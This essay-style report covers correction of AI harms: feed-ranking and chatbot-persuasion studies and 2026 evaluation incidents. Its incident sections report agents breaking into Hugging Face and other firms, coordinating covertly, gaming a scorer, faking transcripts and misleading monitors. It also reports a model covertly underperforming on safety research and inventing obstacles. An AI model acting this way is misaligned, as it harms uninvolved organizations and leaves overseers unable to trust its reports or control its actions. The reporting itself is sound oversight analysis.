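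AI agents also have bottlenecks. Many companies rent their models from a few developers and run them in a few firms' data centres, so a developer could suspend a faulty model for thousands of customers at once. But those customers might include hospitals and power companies, which can't all stop for 15 minutes as a stock exchange can. A developer also can't suspend copies of a model that people run from downloaded weights.

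A sceptic would answer that a pause needs a known trigger and a place to apply it. Suppose a shipping company's agent, a supplier's agent and a bank's agent each appear to behave normally in their own records, but together leave a city short of medicine. No company sees the whole problem, and their dealings don't pass through an exchange. Each company would need to know which number to watch and when to stop, and somebody would need the authority to stop all three. For this reason, the Dubai Financial Services Authority's *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026) treats shrinking response time, shared dependencies and the authority that firms delegate to agents as connected problems.

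Some actions can be reversed, as when a bank refunds a card payment, but people cannot be made to forget private medical records that an agent has published. Agents are also less certain to comply with a halt than trading programs were. An agent told to finish a task by the end of the day might treat a halt as an obstacle and look for another route, much as the routing programs of 2010 did without any intention of evading control. A limit that the agent could not override would still work, but one that relied on the agent to obey might not.

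Companies could close some of these gaps by sharing records of what their agents do, and regulators could close others by requiring a common way to stop those agents. But the American exchanges took almost three years after the crash to install price bands, even though they already had prices to monitor and a regulator in charge, and nobody could deny that the crash had happened.

Speed limits also fail to prevent slow harm. If the S&P 500 fell by 6% a day for ten days, it would lose 46% of its value without triggering a market-wide halt. Investors would notice because they can see the price. People would find it much harder to notice an AI system that changed their opinions by a similarly small amount each day.

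## Ranked social feeds and persuasive chatbots as influences on voters

A factory owner might buy the local newspaper or lobby the mayor, but the pollution itself does not stop people from noticing it, blaming the factory and voting for someone who will fine it. A social media feed or a chatbot can itself influence voters. A feed is an optimizer that chooses what people read, possibly including what they read about the company that runs it. A chatbot can argue with them for as long as they keep replying. If such a system changes what people believe and pay attention to, it could affect whether they notice a harm and whether they press for a remedy.

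People who worry about AI's influence on voters often merge three claims: that AI can change people's opinions, that it does so against their interests, and that it leaves them less able to demand repairs. Each claim needs separate evidence, because AI could change opinions without harming anyone, as a good teacher does, and it could harm people who are still able to complain.

### How an engagement-ranked feed is trained

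Social media feeds used to show the newest posts from the accounts a person followed. An engagement-ranked feed shows the posts the person is most likely to react to. Twitter, now X, published much of its ranking code in March 2023, so outsiders know roughly how its system worked at that time.

The system first gathered about 1,500 candidate posts, some from accounts the user followed and some from strangers. For each post, a neural network estimated the probability that this user would like it, repost it, reply to it and so on. The network had learned from records of what users had seen and done, adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions matched their reactions. The system then multiplied each probability *p* by a weight *w* and added the results:

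score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …

Posts with high scores went near the top, after some filtering for variety, and the user's reactions became new training data.

In the published weights, a like counted 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 13.5 whether furious or grateful, and a report to moderators −369. Suppose a careful explanation of a tax bill has a 4% chance of a like, 1% of a repost and 0.2% of a reply. Multiplying each chance by its weight and adding the results gives a score of 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.027 = 0.057. An insulting post about the same bill has a 2% chance of a like, 1% of a repost, 2% of a reply and 0.02% of a report. Its score is 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.27 − 0.074 = 0.216, nearly four times as high.

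The score doesn't account for whether a post is true or whether the reader will later be glad to have seen it. It also omits the effect on people who never use the platform but live under the governments its users elect, which is an externality in the strict sense. The penalty for reports gives the system some information about harm, but only from readers who object, and readers convinced by a misleading post don't report it.

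*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes a common theory of how ranked feeds could divide people. Users react to posts that match their politics, and the algorithm uses those reactions as a positive signal and shows them more of the same. The theory is plausible, but the experimental evidence for it is mixed.

### No measurable effect on Facebook and Instagram in 2020

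Meta let outside academics run experiments on its platforms around the 2020 US presidential election. In one experiment, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved some consenting users to a feed that showed the newest posts first (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, 2023). Over three months, these users spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Their polarization, political knowledge and other key attitudes did not change significantly.

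In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of echo chambers on 23,377 users. For three months, they cut the share of posts from friends, pages and groups with the user's own politics from about 54% to 36%. This had no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and belief in false claims. The study could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more (3 points on a 100-point scale if the standard deviation is 25). Echo chambers were also less common than critics feared, with only about a fifth of American Facebook users getting more than three-quarters of what they saw from like-minded sources. Political content made up about 7% of the typical user's feed.

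Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users and had a random subset deactivate their accounts for six weeks before the vote. Deactivation had close to zero effect on polarization, turnout and the perceived legitimacy of the election. Leaving Facebook may have slightly reduced votes for Donald Trump, but that result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

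These null results are strong evidence because the samples were large and the researchers chose their outcome measures beforehand. But they cover only a few months of an election in which most people already had firm views. Meta also used emergency measures against misinformation during part of that period, so its ordinary algorithm may have had different effects. Each experiment changed the feeds of only a small share of users. If ranking leads politicians to change what they say to attract attention, people in both the treatment and control groups would hear it, and comparing the groups would miss that effect.

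### Reordering X, and switching it on

Outside researchers have since found ways to experiment on X without the company's help. Piccardi and colleagues wrote a browser extension that intercepted each user's feed and used a language model to identify posts expressing hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour. The extension then moved those posts down for some users and added more of them for others. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 people completed the study, using their normal feeds for three days and changed feeds for the next seven.

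Compared with a control group, users who saw fewer of the hostile posts rated the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale, and users who saw more of them rated it 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. The changed feeds also affected how angry and sad people felt while scrolling, but not how they remembered feeling over the week. About three-quarters of users said the extension had not affected their experience. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that the team removed nothing from the feeds, partly because of concerns about censorship.

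The researchers found no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts. If that holds in larger studies, X could make its feed less divisive without losing much engagement, a much easier fix than asking a factory to give up $10 a ton. But the study was too small to settle this. Users who saw more hostile posts reposted 1.07% of what they saw, compared with 0.52% in the control group, and even that difference was not statistically significant.

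Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested X's own algorithm in the summer of 2023. They paid 4,965 American users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Roughly 1,200 of them had previously used the chronological feed, and some of these now switched to the algorithm. Their views became more conservative. Compared with those who stayed on the chronological feed, they were:

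- 4.7 percentage points more likely to give priority to issues that Republicans care about
- 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable
- 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively

The effect on a combined index of political attitudes was 0.12 standard deviations. This is about the smallest effect Nyhan and colleagues could rule out, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to. As in the Facebook studies, neither party loyalty nor hostility to the other party changed.

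Turning the algorithm off did not reverse the shift, since users who moved from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one kept roughly the same opinions as those who stayed on it. Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason. The algorithm led some users to follow conservative activists, and those accounts stayed in their feeds after the algorithm was gone. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, resources can flow back after OFF, but here the users' own choices preserved part of the change. This suggests that the Meta experiments could have missed an earlier effect, because most of their participants had already used ranked feeds for years.

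People who choose a chronological feed tend to be older, more educated and more interested in news than people who accept the default. Adjusting for such traits did not remove the asymmetry, but unmeasured differences might explain some of it. The shift also seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, and it was observed with only one company's algorithm during one summer.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

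A feed can only choose among posts that somebody has written, whereas a chatbot can answer a person's particular objection. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest study of political persuasion by chatbots, in which 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 issues with one of 19 language models. The researchers asked participants how much they agreed with a political statement before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average, and compared the change with that in a control group.

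Chatbots told to present facts and evidence were the most persuasive, moving people by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for those simply told to be persuasive. Telling stories or appealing to people's moral values worked less well than giving information. Using personal details about the participant, which many people had feared would be powerful, added only about 0.4 points. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found no clear benefit from tailoring messages. They found no clear benefit from interaction either, whereas in the British study a conversation was 41–52% more persuasive than a written message.

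Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, but training a model specifically to persuade could have a larger effect. In one method, a second model predicted which of at least 12 possible replies would change the person's mind most, and the chatbot sent that one. This raised the effect of a model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a leading commercial model. A company that limits its own chatbot therefore does not prevent others from building a persuasive one.

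Accuracy fell, as a variable left out of the objective might. Overall, 81% of the chatbots' claims were rated accurate. But when the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and only 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Selecting the most persuasive replies also slightly reduced accuracy. Falsehood itself did not seem to help, because a model told to invent information was no more persuasive. More likely, a chatbot under pressure to produce more claims gets more of them wrong.

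A companion study in *Nature* tested chatbots on actual election choices. In its American experiment, 2,306 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in 2024. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the average shift at 2–3 points on a 100-point scale. Most people who move a few points still vote the same way, so this does not mean that 2–3% of voters switched sides. Smithsonian magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* reports shifts of around ten points among people in Canada and Poland who initially opposed the chatbot's candidate.

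In all three countries, chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, even though the researchers had told the chatbots to stick to facts. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. Outside an experiment, voters might refuse to talk to a chatbot, or might trust it more because they don't know it favors a candidate.

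### Experts lost, but the effect faded

Chatbots now persuade better than skilled people do, at least in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared chatbots with ordinary people, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, researched them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. After being coached against the chatbot that had beaten them, the debaters narrowed the gap but did not close it.

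The chatbot's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited a chatbot to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. A speed limit might therefore help with persuasive chatbots as it does with trading, though a slowed chatbot could still talk to a million voters at once.

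Most of the change did not last. In the 2025 study, 36–42% of the effect remained after a month. In the 2026 follow-up, five to ten months later, the chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Chatbots also raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later.

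The number of people a system reaches could easily matter more than how persuasive it is. If a campaign got 2% of voters to have one such conversation, and each of them was still 1.9 points closer to its position months later, average opinion across the electorate would move by 0.04 points. That might decide an extremely close contest but very few others. A general-purpose chatbot that people consult every week, or a feed they read every day, could have a larger total effect even if it were much less persuasive. No experiment has yet measured the effect of years of such exposure.

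### Do people learn to resist?

Audiences might learn to discount what chatbots tell them, as they have learned to discount advertisements. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested this in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* with 2,144 Americans who held a belief that most economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants read that ChatGPT was biased against their party before it tried to correct their belief. Those who read the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more, but the warning reduced persuasion by only 28%.

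The warning made people resist a correction, so discounting can block good arguments as well as bad ones. People are also poor at knowing when to be suspicious. In the 2026 experiments, whether listeners thought a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false. Politicians could teach their supporters to distrust any chatbot that contradicts them, which would make good information less useful without doing much to stop propaganda.

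Rival persuaders might also cancel each other out. If both parties use equally good chatbots on the same voters, a 3-point push in each direction leaves opinion about where it started. The *Nature* experiments support this to some extent, since chatbots could move people towards either side. Cheap persuasion could even help a small charity compete with a rich opponent. But many issues have only one well-funded side, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI developers could gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Balance is least likely on how tightly to regulate those developers, because they would own the chatbots both sides use.

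### When is a changed opinion a harm?

Experiments provide good evidence that chatbots can change people's opinions, but the evidence for feeds is more mixed. The evidence on whether these changes are against people's interests is much weaker. The size of a shift doesn't show whether a person who became more conservative after using X, or more favourable to Harris after talking to a chatbot, was misled or heard a good argument for the first time.

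False claims are a better sign of harm. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive chatbot would move people by about 16 points, with nearly 30% of its claims inaccurate. David Rand, a senior author of both 2025 studies, notes in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that even accurate claims can mislead by leaving things out. But DiGiuseppe and Robison's chatbot moved people towards the expert consensus. The deactivation study *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* links one platform to both a benefit and a harm. To test whether persuasion serves people's interests, researchers could show participants the full evidence afterwards and ask whether they still hold their new opinion.

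In *Post-AGI Economies* (April 2026), Perrier tries to bring such effects into the economics of externalities. The paper starts from the first welfare theorem, a standard result that justifies leaving many decisions to markets. Under strict conditions, once a competitive market has settled, nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off. One condition is that no external effects go unpriced. The theorem also takes people's preferences as given, so it doesn't cover a company that changes what its customers want.

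Perrier writes a person's welfare as *W*(*x*, *r*, *s*), where *x* is the person's goods, *r* is the rights that protect their ability to choose, and *s* is the surrounding institutions. An autonomy externality occurs when someone's action changes *W* through a channel that no price, right or institution covers. Perrier is most concerned with attention, beliefs and how preferences form. For example, a company might sell a cheap AI service and use it to manipulate what customers want. The market for the service would work normally, but the theorem could no longer show that the outcome was efficient.

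The proposed remedy is either a version of Pigou's tax or direct regulation of the manipulation. The tax is harder to set than one on smoke. Suppose a video app costs $10 a month, and someone would pay at most $4 for it today but up to $12 after a year with a feed designed to be hard to put down. The customer gains $2 a month judged by the later preference and loses $6 judged by the earlier one. A regulator who looked only at sales and complaints would see a satisfied customer and set no tax. Perrier argues that satisfying a preference somebody induced is not the same as satisfying one the person formed freely, but the distinction is hard to draw, since friends and schools also shape what people want.

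One objection is that manipulation is an ordinary market failure that economists already understand. Perrier largely accepts this but replies that AI makes manipulation more common and turns the formation of preferences into an engineering target. The theorem shows when a guarantee of efficiency no longer applies, not that people are worse off. It also compares outcomes while holding institutions fixed. But in a democracy, voters choose the institutions that would regulate the manipulation, and it may have changed those voters' beliefs.

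### Can people still demand repairs?

None of these experiments measured whether a feed or chatbot made people less willing to complain about it or support its regulation, though some of the results from X are suggestive. Its algorithm showed posts from news organizations 58% less often than the chronological feed did, and posts from political activists 27% more often. News organizations are one of the main ways people learn about harm. The algorithm also made some users more hostile to criminal investigations of a politician, which are a way of holding powerful people to account. But even if those users were wrong about the investigations, that doesn't show they had lost the ability to demand that harms be fixed.

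Other evidence points the other way. Leaving Facebook or Instagram before the 2020 election reduced people's political participation, mainly online, so the platforms seem to help people take part. AI might improve political discussion too. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (2023), Argyle, Bail and colleagues gave one person in a divisive online conversation an assistant that suggested better ways to phrase messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents speak, without changing their positions on policy. AI also became an issue in the 2026 American elections despite feeds and chatbots. The claim that AI persuasion weakens correction therefore remains mostly a hypothesis.

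Testing it requires data that the companies control. For the 2020 studies, Meta gave academics unusual access and agreed that it could not block publication. Access for other researchers then narrowed. Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023 and began charging some users tens of thousands of dollars a month. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, which journalists and researchers had used to track what was spreading on Facebook. Its replacement was open only to approved academics and non-profit researchers.

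Browser extensions avoid the need for permission, but studies that use them have limitations. Piccardi and colleagues had to ask people to use X only through its website, although many normally use the app. Gauthier and colleagues had to rely mostly on participants' word that they had stayed on the assigned feed. Independent researchers who study chatbots can create their own conversations, but they generally cannot see what a company's chatbot tells millions of users in private.

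European law has widened access again. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request internal data from the largest platforms to study risks to the European Union, including its elections. That month the European Commission also preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to get public data. In December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. A regulator with this power can demand evidence even if voters have noticed nothing wrong.

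American lawsuits have produced unpublished evidence from the companies. Filings that became public in November 2025 described an internal Meta study in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The plaintiffs accused Meta of suppressing the result, while Meta said it had stopped the study because the method was flawed. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a case about child safety. A Los Angeles jury then awarded $6 million to a young woman who said Instagram and YouTube had damaged her mental health.

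In those cases, people knew they had been hurt, and a court could recognize their injuries. A voter whose view of the war in Ukraine shifted after seven weeks on X would have trouble proving an injury, and would probably describe the new view as an honest opinion.

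## AI break-ins during tests in 2026 and the checks inside AI companies

The organizations that AI agents broke into in 2026 could prove an injury more easily, but some of them did not know they had been harmed until the developer told them. Before releasing a model, developers test how well it can hack so that they can build suitable safeguards. In several of these tests, models went beyond the exercise and entered the computers of uninvolved organizations. Those organizations had to clean up after tests that gave the developers useful information. This is an externality in the same literal sense as the factory's smoke, although the tests also benefit the public and nobody meant any harm.

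### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, the largest break-in hit Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI explains in a technical report that it was running a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to break into a practice program through a particular flaw. The agents were supposed to work alone, without internet access. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that stop its public models from hacking, to measure the models' full ability. Most of the activity came from a very persistent research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

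Many of the 898 tasks were probably impossible. No model has ever solved 198 of them, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. The agents weren't supposed to be able to communicate, but they had found an internal service where they could leave messages, and they used it to reach the internet.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for the safety group Redwood Research. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others ruined their own chances of passing in order to gather information for the group.

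The agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could get it to pass them on tasks they couldn't do. They recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group. The score was their proxy objective, and Hugging Face's security was an omitted variable. Like the police in Christiano's scenario, they put much of their effort into fooling the measurement.

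Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, collected credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator access on several groups of machines. The Decoder reports roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, or about five a minute.

### Ten weeks of warnings

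The first message appeared on 12 May, during training. Around 26 May an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and getting onto the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to ExploitGym, but the people on call advised that the test did not have to stop.

On 4 July the agents overloaded the internal service and it went down. OpenAI rebuilt it, closed the weaknesses it had found and restarted the tests on 7 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), the company believed it had fixed the problem. The agents had a new message board the next day. The leaders in charge of incidents still did not understand that agents were coordinating.

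Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack by an AI system whose owner the company could not identify, and said the company had told law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July OpenAI received another alert, this time about agents attacking its own systems. Its staff then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and Hugging Face recognized two of the credentials as ones it had already replaced. OpenAI informed Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July.

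OpenAI therefore took nine days to connect its agents to the break-in, 69 days after the first message. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or did not act on. OpenAI's staff investigated their alerts, unlike the staff at Knight Capital, but misjudged how serious the problem was.

Hugging Face fixed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and brought in outside specialists. It found no tampering with its public models or data. It also advised its users to replace their own credentials, which left them with some of the recovery work. Agents had copied some private data into public datasets, and someone may have read it even if the copies were later deleted.

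OpenAI stopped all work on the research model on 25 July and cut off most of the ways test agents could reach the internet. The most serious alerts now page staff at any hour, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI designed the monitoring after it knew what to look for.

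In The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, says "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent". A lawsuit could still work fairly well for harm of this size, since Hugging Face knows who caused it and OpenAI could afford to pay. It is less clear that greater liability would have prevented the breach, because the agents had taken down part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure a week earlier, so the company already had a selfish reason to stop them.

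### Four incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. As Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains, staff began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and had identified three break-ins by the next day, the earliest from April. Anthropic contacted the victims on 27 July but could at first reach only two of the three, and neither had noticed anything. The first search missed some transcripts, which in August revealed a fourth incident from January.

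In all four cases, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access and asked it to retrieve a secret from a target machine. But the outside partner that built the tests had left internet access on by mistake, and the instructions did not specify which systems were off limits.

| Model | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Broke into a company that shared a name with the fictional target, took data and deleted records | Recognized that the company was real and continued |
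| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's database | Reasoned its way back to believing in the simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic had not analysed this in depth by September |

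The public repository's own security system removed the malicious package after about an hour. Anthropic offered to help the companies with repairs, but, as with Hugging Face, nobody could make the copied data private again.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, arguing that the models had been wrong, perhaps reasonably, about where they were. It changed its mind in September, after researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original record and made it clearer that the internet was real. The model became more willing to admit that it might do harm, but its behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had been reckless and had read the evidence in a biased way. The research model's decision to stop had looked encouraging in July, but it may have been luck,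 because the model continued the attack in most reruns.

Anthropic's first diagnosis therefore understated how far its own models were at fault. The company says this happened because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. That is a reasonable explanation, but anyone who relied on the July account would have thought that isolating the tests properly was nearly enough to fix the problem.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and built a monitor that blocks escape attempts before they happen. Test partners must now check that each environment is sealed and that each task can be solved. They must also write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the old wording became false when somebody misconfigured a machine. In simulated versions of the Mythos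 5 incident, newer models took the most harmful action in about 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

Both companies suspect that training taught their models some of this behaviour. OpenAI found that its research model had sometimes earned rewards for cheating, and that it cheated more as training went on. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other companies, while the normal versions did nothing as severe. This is good evidence that flawed training tasks can cause such behaviour, though Anthropic could not find a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

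Developers can at least undo training, unlike a break-in. In February, Anthropic noticed an earlier model writing comments to an imaginary reviewer and gaming a reward for honesty. The company went back to a version saved three days before, changed the training tasks and resumed training.

### Other developers and a government tester

CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also entered another company's systems during testing. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems. Meta and Google confirmed the incidents.

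In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute deliberately left the internet connected, as it normally did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. The institute published an account of the incident on 4 August and no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests. Because the institute had no product to sell, commercial pressure cannot fully explain careless testing.

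### Can companies rely on their own monitoring?

The incidents give some support to the argument from precedent. People noticed the harm within months, the damage was limited, and the companies published long and embarrassing accounts of what went wrong. OpenAI's disclosure also led Anthropic to find problems of its own. But if OpenAI's agents had been caught in time, Anthropic might not have looked when it did, and its January incident would have stayed hidden longer. Disclosure depended heavily on the companies' goodwill, though incident-reporting laws could change that.

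There are also far too many records for people to read. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts, which would take one person about 915 years to read at one a minute without sleeping. Anthropic used an automated filter to pick out 9.2 million transcripts and then had Claude review them. The review found no other cases as severe as the four.

An AI reviewer can be misled by the AI it is reviewing. Anthropic tried out new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning convinced them that everything was simulated. The monitors that block actions in real time did catch it. Anthropic also found that some human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier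 models are becoming harder to oversee.

OpenAI's agents also tried to falsify their own records. They did this to fool the automatic scorer and showed little sign of trying to fool people, but people also use these records to investigate incidents. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had faked parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they examined, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. These statements are hard to reconcile without knowing which logs each refers to.

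### What outside reviewers could see and say

Outside reviewers can correct a company's account of itself only if the company gives them access. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, without payment, and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They did not examine how the company had handled the incident or whether its planned fixes would work, so their investigation included no outside assessment of why staff had let the test continue on 27 June.

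METR also reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed little risk of catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm. It acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than the company thinks, and that dangerous abilities could appear suddenly as models grow.

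Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed that the risk had been low in July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put less weight on safeguards or training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Limited abilities provide less reassurance as models become more capable.

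That review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Examples missing from the public version led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have guessed, a conclusion they could not have reached from the public version alone.

METR had much more access for a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. The reviewers again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but they thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold Anthropic had set for itself.

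METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, explains that the company redacted the evidence to avoid helping other developers advance faster. People worried about a race between AI companies might well approve, but other experts cannot check METR's reasoning, and voters and lawmakers have to take its conclusions largely on trust. METR did secure the right to tell readers when a redaction affected its findings.

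Access may be improving. Anthropic has agreed to an investigation of its four break-ins in which METR can see a wide range of records, and employees can share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Employees are another feedback channel, since they may notice problems that the company's monitors miss or its managers would rather not discuss. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

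OpenAI and the three safety researchers it fired disagree about why. In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI says an investigation found that the researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It calls this a breach of trust and says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Korbak says OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing him was how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and the researchers' letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The letter also says how OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had made people less willing to disagree openly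 about safety.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what the policies said. A company that holds dangerous technical secrets needs rules about who can share them. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to outside investigators, because those employees can't see the evidence either. A clear written rule about what staff may tell an approved reviewer would reduce that problem.

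### Could AI speed up the repairs?

People have done most of the repair so far, and they work slowly. If AI speeds up harm, it could also speed up repair. Carl Shulman's reply to Christiano rests on the hope that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to reverse earlier damage.

Chemists needed years to understand the damage to the ozone layer and find substitutes for the chemicals causing it, and a capable AI might have shortened both steps. AI has already helped to shorten part of a repair at Hugging Face. The company's AI tools flagged an intrusion, and AI agents then worked through more than 17,000 recorded events to reconstruct what the attackers had done. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

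The company first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. It succeeded with GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download. Safeguards that protect outsiders from an AI system can also slow those outsiders' defence, and the open model was useful here because nobody can recall it.

Shulman's argument depends on the AI being about as good at repair as at everything else. OpenAI found a case in November 2026 where it wasn't. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research, compared with about 16% on matched coding tasks presented as research into making AI more capable. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had essentially no gap.

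Astra did not disclose that it was doing less. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles, which OpenAI's monitors mostly missed. The company links the drop to the model's ethical doubts. Some tasks involved work such as teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI thinks openly refusing many of them would arguably have been right. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, but OpenAI could not find the exact cause.

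This is a serious problem for anyone counting on AI to do the repairs. A company might assign half of its AI agents to safety and believe its effort was balanced, while those agents did over a third less than they could. A model that underperforms may still achieve more than researchers working without one. The earlier model had no gap, which suggests that developers can avoid it, though it is not reassuring that the gap appeared in the newer model. The study provides no evidence that Astra would underperform as much at cleaning a river or redesigning a social media feed.

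Even a perfectly willing AI would repair only what its owner wanted repaired. A social media company could use aligned AI to make its feed less harmful, but also to make the feed more profitable and lobby against anyone who objected. Shulman's argument is most convincing where the people who control the AI also suffer the damage, as Hugging Face did.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

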